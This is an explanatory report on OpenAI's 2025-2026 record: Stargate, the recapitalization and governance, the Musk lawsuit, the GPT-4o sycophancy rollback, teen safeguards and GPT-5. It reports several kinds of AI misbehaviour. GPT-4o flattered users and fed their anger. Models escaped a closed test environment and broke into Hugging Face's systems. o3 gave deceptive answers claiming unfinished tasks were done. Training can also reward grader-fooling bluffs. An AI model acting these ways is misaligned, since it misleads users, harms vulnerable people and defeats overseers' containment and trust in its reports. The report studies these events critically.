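# OpenAI's blog in 2025: Stargate, the sycophancy rollback, GPT-5 and the recapitalization

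## What did OpenAI promise investors and governments in 2025, and who controls it now?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, and capped the profit that investors and employees could take. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end the nonprofit's control, but the 2019 arrangement was still in place in January 2025.

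OpenAI's main products are language models. A model first learns to predict text from very large amounts of it. In post-training, the developer gives the model examples of good answers, then scores its attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is called a reward signal. Much of what users notice about a model, including its tone, comes from post-training. With a major release, OpenAI usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's safety tests and safeguards. The company tests models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, under its Preparedness Framework, in which a "High" rating requires added safeguards.

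### Stargate

Training and running OpenAI's models takes a great deal of computing power. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said the company "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately.

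Stargate's initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. SoftBank was responsible for financing the project and OpenAI for getting the data centers running. SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. Microsoft and the chip companies Arm and Nvidia joined as technology partners.

The partners said they intended to invest the $500 billion, an average of $125 billion a year, but did not specify each funder's share or the split between equity and debt. They also gave no figure in gigawatts, the usual measure of a data center's size. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) has the same text, followed by the company's general notice to investors that results may differ materially from forward-looking statements.

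A data center project moves from announcement to permits, construction and operation, stages that headlines often run together. In January 2025 the partners described construction in one state, Texas. Elsewhere they were still evaluating sites and finalizing agreements, and ten days later they invited proposals for land and power, so for most of the plan the search for sites was just starting.

The four years run to January 2029, and a little under half of that time had passed by December 2026, so it is too early to call the $500 billion promise kept or broken. The $100 billion promise is harder to check than it looks, because a promise to "begin deploying" the money immediately sets no deadline for spending it all.

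### The AI Action Plan submission

Building on this scale also depends on governments, for energy policy and export rules among other things. In March 2025, while the White House was preparing an AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent it a list of requests. OpenAI (2025) summarized them in *OpenAI's proposals for the U.S. AI Action Plan*:

- relief from state AI laws that it considered overly burdensome, together with a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government
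- export controls that would protect the American lead while promoting American AI abroad, including changes to the "AI diffusion rule", a January 2025 regulation that limited exports of advanced chips by country
- a copyright policy that would preserve the ability of American models to learn from copyrighted material (in US law, the argument that training is "fair use" and needs no permission)
- support for infrastructure, including a modernized energy grid and a trained workforce
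- faster adoption of AI by the US government itself

OpenAI's main reason for all of this was competition with China. It argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with heavy state laws, and that the United States would lose its lead if those companies could not train their models on copyrighted work.

OpenAI proposed an uneven exchange on state laws. Companies would escape binding duties and, in return, offer cooperation they could later withdraw. On copyright, OpenAI said its approach would also protect creators, but the summary includes no means of doing so.

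Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers, AI policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee, campaigned against the restructuring. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group was concerned that a reader of the submission might think OpenAI serves its mission mainly by making useful AI tools, which would leave little difference between OpenAI and an ordinary AI company.

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule. State law still binds OpenAI. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and with the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under the California law if it breaks that framework.

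### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 closing

OpenAI also changed its legal form because it needed capital. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) argued that investors at this scale "need conventional equity", which a capped-profit company could not offer. The board planned to turn the for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

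Charity law gave two state attorneys general a say in OpenAI's recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are, on paper, all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, hired Moelis as financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

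On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general; Jennings's office described its own role as "prompting". OpenAI still went ahead with converting to a PBC and ending the profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) defended the plan against a petition from civic and nonprofit leaders in a letter to Bonta's office.

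Investors seem to have minded the profit caps more than the nonprofit's control. SoftBank had promised to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI itself, and Altman said it stood by that promise after the reversal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025).

In September, board chair Bret Taylor said the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. The recapitalization closed on October 28. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) put the stake at about $130 billion and announced that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, would commit $25 billion to health research and to technical work on resilience against AI risks. The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

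| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and can remove them; approval rights over safety and security |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9 to 19%, from press reports | 26%, plus a warrant |

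OpenAI has not published the figures needed to judge whether the nonprofit got a fair price. The old caps had value only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. The warrant is meant to pay out in similar circumstances, giving the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed neither the number of shares nor the details of the caps. The group also worried that rewarding rapid growth could bias the Foundation toward speed when it should be cautious.

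### How a minority shareholder keeps control

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which it alone holds. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can replace them at any time. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares.

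Other shareholders can push back only by voting to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter allows this with a two-thirds shareholder vote, for up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other owners would need about nine-tenths of the remaining 74%. They would need Microsoft's votes, since everyone else together held 47%. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

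By late 2026 the Foundation's share had fallen to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%. Both fell by nearly the same proportion, as one would expect if the company had issued new shares to others. The Foundation keeps its appointment power, which does not depend on the size of its stake. The shareholders' route has become slightly easier, but it still requires about 86% of the shares outside the Foundation and therefore Microsoft's support. The Foundation's smaller share had grown in value to nearly $200 billion by September 2026.

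Microsoft's influence rests on contracts as well as shares. When the deal closed, Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that count as AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods last until an independent panel verifies that AGI has been reached or until 2030, whichever comes first. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive cloud rights. Microsoft's license had excluded AGI under the old structure, so the nonprofit could keep such a system off the market. Not For Private Gain called the loss of that power "poignant".

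The Foundation keeps its powers as long as it holds the Class N shares, but its board can also choose to give up control. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or to the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to investigate and go to court, but the memorandum includes no explicit veto. OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers will survive it.

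### The attorneys general's conditions, and the overlapping boards

Both attorneys general attached conditions to their decisions not to object. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation and can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may observe the PBC's board but not sit on it. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

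The most serious objection is that the two boards overlap. At the closing, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so when the Foundation's board considers whether to remove a PBC director, almost everyone voting is judging a colleague or themselves. OpenAI said it chose the overlap "to avoid fragmented governance". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit.

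On paper, the overlap does less harm in safety decisions than elsewhere, because directors on either board must consider only the mission when making them. The conflict arises wherever the PBC may weigh profit, and Not For Private Gain gave lobbying as an example. It also arises in deciding what counts as a safety issue. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the term or the 2024 board document that sets out the committee's authority.

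There is now some evidence against Weissman's claim. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He reported no resistance from the company. The public does not know which models these were or how long the delays lasted.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By Not For Private Gain's account, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the models crashed an internal server, the company patched it and resumed cyber testing on July 7. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the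 committee about the earlier warnings.

The group rated the duty to consider only the mission as "potentially noncompliant" because of such incidents. That rating goes further than the evidence, since poor monitoring can come from haste or misjudgment and nobody has shown that directors put revenue first. The group's point about capacity is stronger. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the group found no public sign of staff assigned to help them. It also noted that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the document did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. In August 2026 OpenAI promised a revision.

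Of the 20 commitments that the group checked in September, it rated 13 as met or presumably met and three as potentially breached. The rest were uncertain, partly met or not yet due. One of these was a promise to have, by late October 2026, a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The two directors appointed in July joined both boards, so neither fulfills it. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is joining its board. That would satisfy Delaware's wording if Christiano stays off the PBC's board, but California's memorandum uses the phrase "current" director, which on a strict reading means someone already serving in October 2025.

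Dismissing the chief executive may also have become harder. The nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. A simple majority of that board used to be enough, but bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the agreement of two-thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a report on court documents by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. There were six such directors at the closing, so three could have blocked a dismissal. The analysis came from an expert witness for Musk, who was suing the company at the time.

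### Musk v. OpenAI

According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, asking for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

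On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland took about two hours to reject Musk's claims. The jurors found that he had sued after the three-year limit expired, and Fortune (2026) reported that they did not rule on the merits. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, or consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was advisory. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, the broadcaster DW reported.

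The result left OpenAI's new structure in place but did not settle whether its leaders had broken a charitable trust. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. To revive the case, he would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late.

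## Why did ChatGPT start flattering its users, and what did OpenAI change for people at risk?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update and withdrew it within days. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

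### How the update went wrong

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For these updates, staff often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data.

During reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which the model's responses are scored, OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The model's resulting behavior depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each one.

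In April OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually marks a real problem, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This hypothetical example, with invented scores, shows how a second reward can reverse the ranking of two answers. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. Answer A points out the flaw, and answer B praises the plan.

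| Invented scores | Primary reward | Ratings reward | Total, 20% weight on ratings | Total, 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (points out the flaw) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Answer B (praises the plan) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

A scores higher than B on the primary reward alone, and it still does when ratings carry 20% of the weight. B moves ahead once ratings carry more than a third. Two changes can therefore look harmless in separate tests but do damage together. For example, if each shifted 20% of the weight toward agreeable answers, A would stay ahead after either change but fall behind after both.

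In its early assessment, OpenAI similarly said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It did not publish the real weights or a test that isolated each change, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

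### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users who received the new version in a small trial (an A/B test) seemed to like it. Safety tests could also block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance.

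The trial was weak evidence on this point anyway. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and by which answers users prefer, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A flattering model would do well in both the training and the trial.

The staff who tried the model by hand came closest to finding the problem. Some thought it felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI relied on its measurements over their impression and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

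OpenAI's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out a few days before the May 2 post. It blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, since one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. It left out the new reward signal, the missing test and the testers' doubts. Without those details the episode looked like a problem of taste, when it was also a failure of the release process. In the May 2 post OpenAI promised to change that process:

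- Problems such as hallucination, deception and personality can block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process, alongside better offline tests and user trials.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI improves its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, its public document on how they should behave.
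- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

Outsiders can check the announcements and the published tests, but rarely the first promise, because a launch that OpenAI blocks may leave no public record.

### GPT-5's training and the return of GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model on August 7, 2025. A system prompt is easy to change but has a limited effect, so OpenAI moved its fix into post-training. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy in realistic conversations and used the scores as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better: 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users of the fast model, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

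OpenAI made these measurements itself and did not explain how much the scoring in the test differed from the scoring in training. If the two were similar, the model may partly have learned what the grader rewards. The LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive* raised a related concern that training against noticeable flattery may eventually produce flattery too subtle for people to notice. The post still called the shift away from GPT-4o's obvious flattery a large short-term improvement.

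OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers within days. Some people had grown attached to its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said these subscribers had wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

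The restored GPT-4o was not the April 25 version, but on OpenAI's own test GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5's fast model. As in April, OpenAI favored what users liked over what its other evidence suggested. It also used their feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Business and education customers could use it in their customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers kept access through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI said it retired the model because only 0.1% of users used it each day. That share may understate demand, since only paying subscribers could choose the model, and given ChatGPT's size, it could still represent hundreds of thousands of people.

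### Conversations with people in distress

Flattery matters most when a user is unwell. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had validated their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In the weeks after the suit, OpenAI announced rules for teenagers and changed how ChatGPT responds to anyone in distress.

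OpenAI updated GPT-5 for all users on October 3. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that the updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI trained and evaluated the model using written guides to good and bad responses.

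| | Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in failing responses in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Responses meeting OpenAI's standards in automated tests, August to October versions of GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

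OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and 0.15% of them would be about 1.35 million people. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly. These conversations are so rare that a system sensitive enough to find them also flags many harmless ones.

The most impressive-looking results came from automated tests, and they deserve the most caution. Language models graded the responses, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Choosing cases that an old model failed lowers its score and makes the next model's improvement look larger. The August score of 27% therefore does not mean that GPT-5 failed in most such conversations.

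The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, although the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, not with the August version of GPT-5. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses to hard cases and found a smaller improvement, of 39 to 52%. They agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. If good and bad responses were equally common, raters who guessed would agree about half the time.

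These measures assessed whether a response met OpenAI's standards. None of them covered what happened to users afterwards, so they don't show whether the response helped anyone.

Long conversations are particularly difficult. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations. The nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, tested several companies' chatbots for its *AI Risk Assessment*, published in November 2025. The chatbots often responded well to brief, clear prompts about mental health, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer exchanges like those of real teenagers.

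### Separate rules for teenagers

On September 16, 2025, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) set out how OpenAI would resolve a conflict among its principles. Adults should have wide freedom in how they use ChatGPT, and their conversations should be legally protected like conversations with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for serious threats. For users under 18, OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. For example, ChatGPT could help an adult, but not a teenager, with a fictional story that depicts a suicide. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact their parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

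These rules only work if OpenAI knows who is under 18. *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, described OpenAI's plan for a system to estimate whether a user is under 18. The company promised to use the under-18 version whenever it was unsure. Until the system was ready, it would rely on parental controls, due by the end of that month. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detected that the teenager was in acute distress. In November OpenAI published a Teen Safety Blueprint, which recommended a similar approach as a starting point for lawmakers.

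OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on January 20, 2026, and extended it to the European Union later. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system predicts whether a user is under 18 from how long the account has existed, when and how the user is active, and the age the user gave. Users it classifies as under 18 get less access to graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. An adult misclassified as under 18 can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

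OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort users by age. Profit's *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content. That makes mistakes more serious, because a teenager misclassified as an adult could get access to more than before.

In August 2026 OpenAI combined these measures in a teen version of ChatGPT and added break reminders, eating disorder alerts and a study mode that parents can schedule (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Under OpenAI's rules for this version, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

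### Do the protections work, and did they come too late?

Age prediction reduces privacy even when it works, because OpenAI must analyze adults' behavior to find the teenagers among them. Altman acknowledged that asking adults for identification compromised their privacy, but considered it worthwhile. Alerts may bring help quickly, but they could also endanger a teenager with an abusive parent or discourage one from asking for help at all. To limit these risks, OpenAI restricts what alerts reveal and sends them only in certain high-risk situations.

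The system can also misclassify adults as teenagers and teenagers as adults. Adults can correct the error with a selfie check, but a teenager classified as an adult has little reason to report it. OpenAI's January post gave no error rates for either group.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. On several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers wrote about middle school and gave their age as 13. The replies took that age into account, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version over seven days and about 1,000 prompts. A week is short for a system that relies partly on an account's history, so the test cannot measure how many teenagers the system misses. The result is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's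 promise to choose the under-18 version when in doubt.

The institute also created more than a dozen new teen accounts with linked parents. Testers disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations that lasted up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start to work only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and it added this to its help pages. By the institute's count, some of the accounts had already been linked for more than three hours. After the launch, an account with weeks of test conversations about crises produced two alerts, each within an hour. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. This fits its results, but it could not inspect the system to confirm it.

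ChatGPT's responses to teenagers improved in some ways and got worse in others. Psychiatrists had marked 201 of the test prompts as calling for a crisis resource. After the teen version launched, the share of responses to these prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen version may not have caused these changes. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role play.

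The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer a safe version. OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report. In July, OpenAI had compared keeping teenagers away from AI to keeping an earlier generation off the internet, in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. Such use is a reason to offer teenagers a safe product, but it does not address the evidence that alerts and age prediction failed in tests.

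Critics have a strong case that OpenAI acted late. In May 2025 it acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this had not been a primary focus. It introduced parental controls only in September, after the Raine suit and almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. OpenAI's defense is that use for personal advice had grown quickly, that conversations showing these problems are rare and hard to measure, and that it needed clinicians' help to define a good response. That explains why measurement took time, but OpenAI didn't need to know how common these crises were to introduce parental controls.

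### The states' lawsuits

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Altman and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. According to State AG Report's *Florida AG sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims*, the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing its risks, and collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Florida is asking for damages, civil penalties and court orders.

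On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They rely mainly on consumer protection law, so the cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product, as the newsletter Platformer argued in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI's posts could then help either side, since they record both its safety work and its admissions about what it failed to test.

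OpenAI has replied that its protections for young people are "industry-leading", that no system is perfect and that state rules should cover the whole industry. Platformer expects the company to argue in court that ChatGPT's output is protected speech and that the people harmed were in crisis before they used it. Forty-two states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI, which told Bloomberg Law (2026) that it was cooperating. Private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits, and a California court has coordinated some of those about mental health into a single proceeding. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant facts.

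The eight states' claims were untested allegations when filed. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all of them may concern events before the teen version appeared in August 2026, but the states argue it is far from clear that the current ChatGPT is less dangerous. They want penalties and court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT works.

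## What did GPT-5 and gpt-oss bring, and why do language models make things up?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described it as a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. A reasoning model works through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The fast model succeeded GPT-4o, and the reasoning model succeeded o3.

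### The router and its failure at launch

The router bases its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the task needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training it on data about when users switch models by hand, which responses they prefer and which answers are correct. The router replaced a menu of models that Altman had called a "very confusing mess", as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

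The router failed almost immediately, and some questions meant for the reasoning model never reached it. Altman wrote the next day that the router "was out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). OpenAI adjusted how the router chooses a model and promised to show users which one was answering.

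Routing is hard even when the router is working, because it has to judge a question's difficulty before any model has tried to answer it. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied routing, told Goldman that "making it really work is very nontrivial". Reasoning models also cost more to run. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped routing harder questions to a reasoning model for free users and Go subscribers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

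By then GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's main model. GPT-5.2 came out that month, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-5's removal from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work, on November 17, according to Riley's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (2026).

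### Safe-completions

OpenAI had trained earlier models to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend, so the wording of a request mattered too much. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a risky technical question that o3 answered in full. o3 refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

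GPT-5's safety training is based on the answer instead. Each answer to a safety-related request gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well it complies with OpenAI's content policy and one for how much it helps the user. The reward is the product of the two, so a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is. An answer can also count as helpful if it explains a refusal and offers a safe alternative.

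Suppose someone asks which methods car thieves use most. This is a dual-use question because either a worried car owner or a thief might ask it. Detailed instructions might get 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09 (all scores here are invented). A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods might get 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7, so training favors the overview. OpenAI's policy allows that overview but requires the model to refuse if the user clearly states an intent to do harm.

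To isolate the effect of this method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use and had a reasoning model grade the responses. The version trained on safe-completions was safer than the other on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones.

OpenAI also had people with backgrounds in defense, intelligence and law enforcement try to get help planning violent attacks from GPT-5's reasoning model and o3, without telling them which was which. They rated GPT-5 safer 65% of the time. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so this result is weaker evidence about the training method. The method also scores one answer at a time, so it may not stop someone who collects harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations.

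### Errors and deception in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI reported that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. The reasoning model's answers were about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. A language model with web access graded the answers, and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked.

The size of the improvement depended on the test. On long answers about people and other topics, the reasoning model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, even without web access. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it gave wrong answers 40% of the time without web access, compared with 46% for o3.

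OpenAI separately measured deception, which it defines as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, such as saying a task is finished when it is not. Training can encourage this because a bluff that the grader accepts earns a high reward. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5 impossible tasks during training and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them.

| Test | Deceptive answers, o3 | Deceptive answers, GPT-5 reasoning model |
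|---|---|---|
| Questions about images that OpenAI had removed | 86.7% | 9% |
| Web research with a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome | 47.4% | 16.5% |
| Conversations representative of ChatGPT use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

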